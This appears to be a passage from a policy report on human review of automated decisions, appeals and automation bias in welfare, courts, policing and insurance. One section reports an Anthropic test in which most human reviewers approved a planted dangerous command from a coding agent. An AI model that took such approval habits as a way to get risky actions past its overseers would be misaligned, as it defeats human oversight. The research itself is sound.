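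The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled over a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding people made the results worse when the AI was better than they were, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone.

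That pattern fits the table at the start of this section, in which the same reviewer improves a poor system's decisions and worsens a good one's. It also fits the MABA-MABA trap, the mistake of assuming that a human and a machine working together will combine their strengths. But the comparison sets a high standard, because a team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the people did before they had it. An agency that cannot legally let software decide may care only about that improvement.

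An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, described in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, shows why organisations might keep a human in the loop even if it makes decisions less accurate. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could choose help from a statistical model's estimate or another person's, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and this rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

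Being able to override the algorithm made the students more willing to use it, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust badly wrong estimates, where a safeguard is most needed, than slightly wrong ones, and when they did adjust the badly wrong ones, they changed them by less. The students were not trained officials and nobody's livelihood depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a benefits office.

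Most of this research predates current AI models. Medicine has moved faster than government in testing language models with professionals. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as those without it, but GPT-4 alone did considerably better than either group. This is consistent with the meta-analysis, in which people using an AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than they were.

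In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where the usual roles were reversed. The clinician decided first, and a language model then warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A benefits office could do the same by having an official assess the claim before software checks her decision, but it would lose most of the savings that lead agencies to buy automated systems.

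Both medical studies used models that OpenAI has since replaced, but courts are much further behind. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal justice and found that most tools in use still rely on older statistical methods. They found only one real-world system built on advanced machine learning, and concluded that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. The court studies therefore provide little evidence on whether an official could improve on a program that reads the whole file. To improve on a more accurate program, an official would have to be more selective about which decisions to override.

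### When an override is likely to help

The successful overrides in these studies mostly came from people who had information the system lacked. The best bail judges considered defendants' mental health, and the Colorado teams discussed changes in the family. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from radiology, where an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

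Extra information is not enough, however. The weaker bail judges received the same kind of report as the strong ones and used it to make worse decisions. An office might therefore require anyone who overrides the system to name a fact the system lacked and explain why it matters. Suppose this rule made the reviewer in the opening example more cautious, so that she reversed 40 per cent of wrong decisions and 2 per cent of right ones. She would correct 40 errors and introduce 18, so the total would fall from 100 to 78. Some people she would previously have helped would lose out. Some officials would invent reasons, but the office could check the facts they gave.

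Even a very large error can look plausible to someone who sees only a system's output, but an employee who looks into the underlying record can see a mistake like the one false record that led an automated background check to wrongly flag Catherine Taylor. The Allegheny call screeners resisted faulty scores, while the ETH students did worst on the largest errors. The most likely explanation is that the screeners had a separate source of information, and the students had only a short profile to compare with the estimate.

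People also need to find out how their decisions turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted whether offenders would reoffend. In a well-known study by Dressel and Farid, participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and they did relatively well. People were considerably less accurate in studies that gave no immediate feedback.

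Officials rarely get feedback like this, and what they get is lopsided. A bail judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after she releases him, but she can never learn whether a defendant she detained would have committed one. A benefits officer who wrongly stops a payment may hear nothing unless the claimant appeals. Reports of failures can even make decisions worse, as they did for the judges who became harsher after hearing about a different defendant's violent crime. An agency could give its staff more balanced feedback by rechecking a random sample of decisions, including some in which the official followed the system and some in which she overrode it.

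Officials' own interests can also distort their overrides. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect for themselves. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm had recommended it.

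Elections seem to have a comparable effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon went back to normal. The election raised the stakes only for the judges. Their decisions got harsher but not noticeably better, since misconduct rates barely changed.

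### What accuracy leaves out

An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, so wrongly detaining a man who lives alone counts the same as wrongly detaining a mother whose children then go into care. Angelova and colleagues partly addressed this problem by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so that an assault counted for more than a missed court date. Ninety-one per cent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm, so they were probably not sacrificing accuracy on minor offences to prevent serious ones.

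But that calculation counts only the harm that released defendants do. It treats a detention that means a few unpleasant nights the same as one in which someone loses a job and a home. A judge who released a mother and detained a slightly safer man with no dependants would do worse on this measure, even if she had reduced the total harm. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so this reasoning would not have excused them. Officials in many other settings may properly consider how a decision affects the person and their dependants.

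In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores to help them decide which offenders could safely avoid prison. The scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, partly because judges systematically departed from the recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and that they appeared to use the scores less over time.

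Many people think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime and has more to lose from prison. A judge who agrees can accept a risk score as accurate and still give the younger offender a lighter sentence, because the score measures risk and not what the offender deserves. This leniency looks like a mistake if it is judged by reoffending alone.

The same freedom also lets judges act on prejudice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race also predicted departures from Virginia's recommendations, with black defendants receiving longer sentences. Mercy and bias both appear in sentencing data as departures from the score, so a court that wants to allow mercy but prevent bias has to ask judges for their reasons.

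Overrides can defeat a policy even when each one seems sensible. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who choose an algorithm to serve some public aim from the officials who apply it to individuals. A government that wants more mothers to return to work, for example, might design its software to offer them training places. A job centre official who prefers to give the places to whoever will find work fastest could undo this policy without breaking any rule, perhaps unintentionally if they don't know what it is for. The researchers prove that such officials can make the government's choice of algorithm the wrong one, even if they are allowed to change only a small share of its recommendations.

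Measured outcomes are also incomplete. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes never reach the police, and that recorded crime depends partly on how much a place spends on policing. If police patrol one district more heavily, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour. A judge who discounts the scores of people from that district may be correcting a fault in the data, but a study that measures success by arrests will count some of her overrides as errors.

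These studies also don't measure whether the person affected had someone who would answer for the decision. People who value this for its own sake might have to accept more errors to get it. In the opening example, the reviewer added 30 errors to every 1,000 decisions. If all errors are equally serious, those 30 are what people would accept in exchange for a person who has considered each case and can defend the result. That would be a poor exchange if she had approved most of the files without reading them.

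## Why reviewers so often approve what the system says

In many offices, approving the system's recommendation is the sensible choice for each file. An official can therefore approve nearly everything without being lazy or in awe of computers, but as a result nobody checks the system.

### How a power to override decays

Imagine a benefits official who receives 60 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong once in 50 cases. Checking a file properly takes ten minutes, so checking all of them would take ten hours. She checks five and approves the rest, which means she finds a mistake about once every ten working days. Because almost every check confirms the recommendation, she will probably come to feel that checking is a waste of time, do less of it, and pay less attention when she does.

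In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same complaint as Green about asking staff to catch the mistakes of a system that outperforms them. She added that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job also weakens the abilities it requires. People who mostly approve have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider another explanation, so they get worse at both.

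Disagreeing with the system also takes more work than agreeing and carries more personal risk. Suppose the official thinks there is an even chance that a recommendation is wrong. She can approve it with one click, but overriding it takes a quarter of an hour of writing and puts her name on the result. If she wrongly overrides it, her supervisor can see that the mistake was hers, whereas a wrong approval looks like the system's mistake and perhaps nobody will notice it. So she has good reason to approve the recommendation unless she is nearly certain it is wrong, however much the claimant stands to lose.

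Employers can make this worse by setting targets that reward volume over accuracy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients had declared with their tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many processed them without proper review while working under such targets.

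### What the experiments found

Automation bias, or following a system despite other evidence, is different from rubber-stamping, in which the reviewer never looks at that evidence. Giving an official more time might stop her from rubber-stamping without reducing her automation bias.

Experiments on doctors show the bias fairly clearly. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced readers. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS, which describes both experiments, warns that explanations can give people false confidence in a system.

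The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with human resources and banking professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of them in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

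Some of the professionals chose unaided. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told them which AI had produced the grades. The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly above chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI every time.

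Official summaries of this experiment can leave opposite impressions, though both are accurate. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission blog, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a generic AI as one programmed for fairness. Overseers didn't defer to the generic AI, but they didn't correct for its bias, and even its weak influence mattered. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

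Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. "Aversion" may be too strong, since nobody in the experiment received advice from a human expert, and the professionals might have ignored that too. The experiment also left out most of the pressures that make officials approve. Participants had no backlog to clear, and no supervisor asked them to justify a disagreement. They may behave differently in their real jobs. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

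### Job centres, police stations and insurers

Polish job centre clerks worked under all of those pressures. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that in 2014 each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, the interviews that fed the scoring system lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a question. A clerk who wanted to change the computer's classification had to type a justification, and an on-screen message reminded her that the system recorded every change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Clerks changed 0.58 per cent of classifications, even though nearly half of them had made at least one change and so knew how to do it.

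That figure understates how much the clerks influenced the results, because they could change the computer's inputs instead of overriding its output. The form listed 22 possible reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and homelessness was not among them. If a person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, one clerk would tick "too much competition". Another tactic was to make sure the person ended up in the third group, which received very little help, whatever the automatic scoring produced. A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes staff who were critical of the algorithm but worked around it without openly correcting it. The rule that clerks must justify their overrides therefore left much of their discretion intact and unrecorded.

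In Spain, police officers who handle domestic violence cases ask the victim a series of questions and enter her answers into VioGén, a program that rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. Officers are trained to overrule the rating when the evidence calls for it. Officials said officers accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The article also describes a judicial review of 98 women killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. The program had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk.

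The review covered only women who died, so it can't show whether an attentive officer would have raised their ratings, or how often low ratings are wrong. The interior ministry's figures give a better idea of the error rate. About 14 per cent of women with a low rating, and 8 per cent of those with a negligible one, reported further harm.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out more. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered the ministry a free internal audit. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas had to reverse-engineer the system. Its report, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also gives the 95 per cent figure. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the ministry has seldom given academics access to the data. The acceptance rate could therefore reflect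 a good program, deferential officers or both. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025.

The most extreme figures come from an American lawsuit and remain allegations. The news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica cited company documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take doctors about 100 hours. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a further allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading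 and inflammatory".

In 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, noting Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A ruling at that stage decides whether the policyholders have a case to argue, not whether their account is true. In August 2026 the two sides were still asking for more time, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). If the allegations are true, the company built a process in which the doctor only signed. Automation bias would not explain those approvals, because nobody can weigh evidence in 1.2 seconds.

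### Software agents that ask permission

Programmers now face the same problem. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can carry out long tasks by itself but was designed to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

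Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate proves little. To test how users respond to a harmful one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

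Unlike the Polish and Spanish figures, this experiment includes a case with a known right answer. Its weaknesses are that Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check, and that the testers were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. They might have been more careful with their own code. The decline over a session fits with vigilance wearing off, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

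The same company reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. A plan may contain more to dislike, but users also know what they want from a task, whereas a single command can mean little to them without its context. People seem more willing to object when they have their own view to compare with the system's.

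### Why judges ignore the score

American bail judges override algorithms far more often than Polish clerks do. Judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, and court commissioners in Dane County did so in about 25 per cent.

Judges can disagree more easily than the Polish clerk could, which explains the difference better than lack of time does. The city's bail hearings rarely lasted five minutes, about as long as a Polish interview. But judges were deciding bail long before anyone gave them a score, and they don't need a manager's approval to depart from one. The Polish clerk had to record her reasons in a system that her ministry could inspect. Judges also had a report on the defendant on which to base a different opinion.

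Evidence from elections gives this explanation some support. Judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, when they could have lost their jobs for releasing the wrong person. The Joint Research Centre's professionals also fit the explanation, since they could disagree freely and did. But these groups differ in country, occupation and software, so the comparison only suggests a cause.

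Overriding a system is no more a sign of careful review than approving what it recommends. Most of the judges who overrode the algorithm made worse decisions than they would have by following it. If an agency makes it easier to disagree, officials will override the system more often, but whether those overrides are good depends on what the officials know.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nominally in control of an automated system can take the blame when it fails. In her account, this protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

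In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's design did too little to keep her attentive. She was at fault, and Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Elish, whom the EDPS quotes, argues that expecting someone to take over at the last minute makes human performance worse. Detroit's police chief likewise blamed his officers for the false facial recognition match.

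Reviewers can fear blame for departing from the score and still end up blamed for following it, because the two kinds of blame arrive at different times. A supervisor can spot an override the same afternoon, whereas an ordinary wrongful approval may never come to light. People look for the person who could have stopped it only after a disaster. An official with 60 files a day can't protect herself by checking a few more of them, because she doesn't know which one will end in disaster. Harsher punishment for missed errors would therefore do little to improve her work, and might lead her to block anything that looked unusual.

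The crumple zone also undermines one reason for wanting a human to decide. Tasioulas wants someone who can defend a decision to the person it affects. A clerk who had no time to examine a score can't explain why it was right, even though she can be punished for approving it.

### What might help

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. But awareness doesn't give overseers more time or make it easier to justify an override to a manager. Other remedies change the work itself, though the evidence for most of them is limited.

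An office can ask the official to record her own decision before she sees the score. Mitchell and colleagues cite experimental research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. But less agreement is an improvement only if the official's disagreements are sound. Clinicians in the Nairobi study decided first and made fewer errors with the tool than without it, but the study did not test the opposite order, so we can't tell whether deciding first helped. The EDPS also suggests having two officials judge a case independently, which would cost about twice as much.

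Planted test cases address the boredom of checking files that are nearly always right. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. The EDPS credits this technique with keeping screeners alert. If a tenth of the files in the imaginary benefits office contained a planted mistake, an official who checked five files a day would find one about every other day. But a mistake in a benefits file is harder to fake convincingly than a weapon in a suitcase, so planted mistakes may not keep officials alert in the same way. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands to measure reviewers, not to train them. An agency that ran such a test would at least learn whether its own staff catch nine errors in ten or one in seven.

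The evidence for training is somewhat firmer. The EDPS reports research showing that people are less prone to automation bias if they see the system fail during training. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance on a system, while Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can increase it.

The case for a minimum review time rests on a calculation, not on evidence from a trial. At five minutes each, Cigna's reported 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is the work of almost 80 full-time doctors over the two months. A minimum would force an organisation that promises human review to pay for the time it takes. It can't ensure that reviewers use that time to read the file, and bail judges show that officials can spend several minutes on a case and still decide it badly.

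Requiring officials to log their reasons can backfire, as it did in Poland, where they had to justify only disagreement with the system. An agency could even out the effort by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals. Requiring officials to name a fact the system lacked before they override it, as some propose, may make overrides more accurate, but it also makes overriding more work than clicking to approve. The Polish experience is evidence against requiring reasons only for overrides, but it doesn't show whether requiring them for some approvals too would work.

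Finally, an office can save human attention for decisions that are serious or hard to reverse. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check reviews only actions that could do real damage, and the agent may read files and make edits that the user can undo without going through it. In both the original design and the 2026 announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In a benefits office, the software might approve payments without a person but never stop them without one.

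Reviewers may prefer this kind of work too. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every mark, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but didn't measure how many errors each one caught.

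If an office uses the system's score to choose which cases people review, reviewers may never see the most dangerous mistakes. A Spanish police force that reviewed only high ratings would have missed all 55 of the women whom VioGén had placed at negligible or low risk. An office would do better to choose cases by how much harm a wrong decision could do, and to add a random sample of those that look safe.

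## Appeals by the people affected

The reviewers described so far work inside the office and mostly see what the system shows them. An appeal brings in the person who often knows most about the case and has the strongest reason to find a mistake. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest automated decisions, as people in the EU already do. Their proposed right, modelled on due process, would let people appeal a decision but not veto it, and would supplement rules for whole systems.

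One argument for appeals is that they concentrate staff time on decisions that somebody suspects are wrong. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. If officials spent ten minutes on each, they would need nearly 17,000 hours. If software made the decisions and 2,000 people appealed, officials could spend two hours on each appeal and need only 4,000 hours. They would also have the appellant's account, and officials who improve on a system's decisions usually do so because they have information the system lacks.

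An appeal can also protect dignity, because the appellant gets a hearing, reasons and a person who will answer for the result. That would give Tasioulas most of what he asks for, at least for people who appeal, but it comes too late to satisfy Susienka.

### What an appeal needs

People can contest a decision only if they know that it exists and that they can contest it, have enough explanation to judge whether contesting it is worthwhile, and have a route to a reviewer. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) identifies these requirements in its analysis of submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. None of the submissions described the route to a reviewer in detail, and they did not agree on what the review should look like or who should run it.

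Ordinary administrative law has more developed rules for appeals. Under the Australian rules described in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), someone with the right to appeal can request a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A "merits review" then checks whether the decision was right, given the facts, law and policy, while a "judicial review" checks only whether the agency decided lawfully. A claimant whose income was recorded wrongly needs a merits review, since an agency can make that mistake while following a lawful procedure.

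*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies keep old versions of their software so that they can reproduce any decision when someone challenges it. Human offices never had this requirement. If an agency has kept only its updated model, and that model approves a claim the old one refused, nobody can tell whether the refusal rested on a false record, a fault in the old model or neither.

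An explanation of the decision may also be less useful to someone appealing than it seems. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from "recourse", which means accepting the decision and learning what to change for next time. Telling a rejected loan applicant to pay off her other loan and apply again is recourse, which doesn't help if she thinks the bank should have approved her the first time.

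Most explanation software shows how a model's output would change if the facts were slightly different. Suppose it reveals that a rejected applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That looks absurd, and it suggests that the model makes mistakes about people somewhat like her. But it doesn't show that the model was wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the institution's own standards:

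- a false entry in the file that changes the outcome, such as a salary recorded twice
- a fact that the system ignored and that settles the matter, such as proof that a suspicious deposit was a loan from the claimant's sister
- a conflicting prediction from another model that has just as much support as the one the institution used.

A claimant can often find the first two kinds of evidence herself if she can see her file. To get the third, she would need the agency, or an expert with access to its data, to run other models. The argument from rival models is also easier to dispute. If two equally good models disagree about a claimant, the agency had no good reason to prefer the one that refused her, but she hasn't shown that she qualifies. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

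Even a well-designed appeal procedure can exclude people if it takes too much effort to use. Landau and colleagues point out that low-income people find it especially hard to contest a cut in benefits, because they can't afford a lawyer, free legal services are overstretched, and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for relatives. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports the objection that a right to contest puts an undue burden on the person affected, who has to start the appeal. If an agency makes a thousand mistakes in one run of a program, a thousand people may each have to appeal to get them corrected.

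### Whether a human makes it feel fairer

If the argument from dignity is right, people should think a process fairer when a human can step in. Experiments support this only in part. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants. Each participant read about a city that used either software alone or software and a human to look for illegal holiday lets.

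Participants rated the combination of human and software as more able and more benevolent than the software alone, and probably as having more integrity. Those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also tended to think the process fair. Perceived benevolence was not linked to fairness in the same way. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a kind manner on the telephone will do less for an agency's reputation than a reviewer who plainly knows the rules and applies them honestly. It made no clear difference whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, or whether its data was public.

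Earlier experiments gave weaker results. Yurrita and colleagues describe two that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a human supervising the software. A third found that human involvement could help, depending on how complex the task was and whether participants compared the arrangements side by side.

Participants in the 2025 experiment judged a description of a process and did not appeal against anything, so it can't show how people feel after a reviewer has turned them down. The robot-court experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia is more relevant, because its participants cared about having a hearing and a decision they could understand, and an appeal can provide both. But people can also misjudge a process. A reviewer who signs without reading may reassure claimants as much as one who reads, until they learn that she didn't read their claims.

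### When the harm comes first

A mother whose benefit stops in March may be evicted in April and win her appeal in June. The agency can repay the money, but it can't give her back the flat, and her son may already have had to leave his school. Similarly, a patient who needs rehabilitation straight after an operation gains little if it is approved three months later.

Ji proposes "counterfactual reparation" for such cases, meaning that an institution should acknowledge and make up for the alternatives a person lost when an AI-guided decision went wrong. The mother, for example, might get priority for a new flat and a school place as well as the missing payments. Most appeal systems offer less than this, and sometimes no remedy would be enough. Appeals therefore work best for decisions an institution can fully reverse, such as a refused refund, and worst for some of the outcomes people most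 want a human to consider.

### How many mistakes appeals correct

American health insurance provides some of the best figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide publicly funded cover, mainly to people over 65. Nearly all their members need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. Insurers use both software and staff to decide, and the published figures don't separate the two.

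Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Government inspectors found that appeals succeeded more often when the request was for short-term care in a skilled nursing facility, usually after a hospital stay. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that in June 2024, 19 insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals of such care that patients appealed, but patients appealed only 18 per cent of them.

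| Refusals | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Overturned, of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed refusals in 2025. This figure is lower than the earlier one, but it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it doesn't show that success rates fell.

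When few people appeal, even perfect reviewers can't correct most mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 800 mistakes and leaves 9,200 in place. Perfect reviewers would correct another 200, whereas doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would correct another 800.

A high success rate on appeal does not prove that most refusals are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. In the 2024 figures, appeals overturned 9.3 per cent of all refusals, and nobody appealed against 88.5 per cent. Even if the reviewers got every appeal right, the share of wrong refusals could have been anywhere from 9.3 per cent, if every unchallenged refusal was correct, to 97.8 per cent, if none was.

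Narrowing that range requires examining refusals that nobody challenged. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) did this using a random sample of requests that 15 large insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. After coding experts and doctors reviewed the files, the office estimated that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier study by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75 per cent of appealed refusals between 2014 and 2016, but that figure also included refusals to pay for treatment already given.

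The gap between 13 and 75 per cent has several likely causes. Patients and doctors have more reason to appeal when their case is strong. They can also add a missing document, which turns a refusal that was reasonable on the original file into an approval. The inspectors looked only at what was in the file, so they would have counted such a refusal as correct.

Insurers may also grant some appeals to avoid further scrutiny. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and the subsidised insurance marketplace have no such automatic step, and their largest insurers overturned 47 and 43 per cent of appealed refusals respectively. According to KFF, the inspectors suggested that the automatic step may explain part of the difference from Medicare Advantage, because it encourages insurers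 there to look closely at the first appeal.

A 13 per cent error rate is much less alarming than 75 per cent, but appeals left many of the mistakes uncorrected. Patients appealed 7.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019, according to KFF, and a little over 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about six refusals in every hundred, while the inspectors' sample suggests that 13 were wrong. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of those 13, more than half the mistakes would have stood unless insurers caught them themselves. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different groups of insurers.

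Low success rates are equally hard to interpret. The 28.7 per cent rate for traditional Medicare might mean that its refusals were usually right, or that its reviewers were too reluctant to overturn them.

Social media provides evidence about appeals on a much larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to give users reasons for removing a post or suspending an account, and to offer a free complaint procedure that doesn't rely solely on software. Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. In the law's first two years, according to the European Commission, platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the decisions that users challenged internally. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found against the platform in 52 per cent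 of the cases they closed. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so these rates also come from a small, self-selected group.

### Two public failures

England's exam grades in 2020 show how quickly a government can correct many decisions at once when it wants to. Ministers had cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in every subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. A brilliant pupil could miss a top grade because nobody at her school had recently earned one.

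When the results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' grades. Pupils could not appeal directly. Their schools could appeal for them, but only on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. Pupils protested in the streets, newspapers reported their stories, and members of the governing party complained. Four days later the government dropped the model and gave each pupil the teacher's grade if it was higher.

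That decision helped pupils who would never have appealed, but it also inflated grades. Teachers had been generous, and the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Some universities had already filled their places. Political pressure worked because so many families got bad news on the same morning. That pressure is harder to build when people lose a benefit one at a time, on different days.

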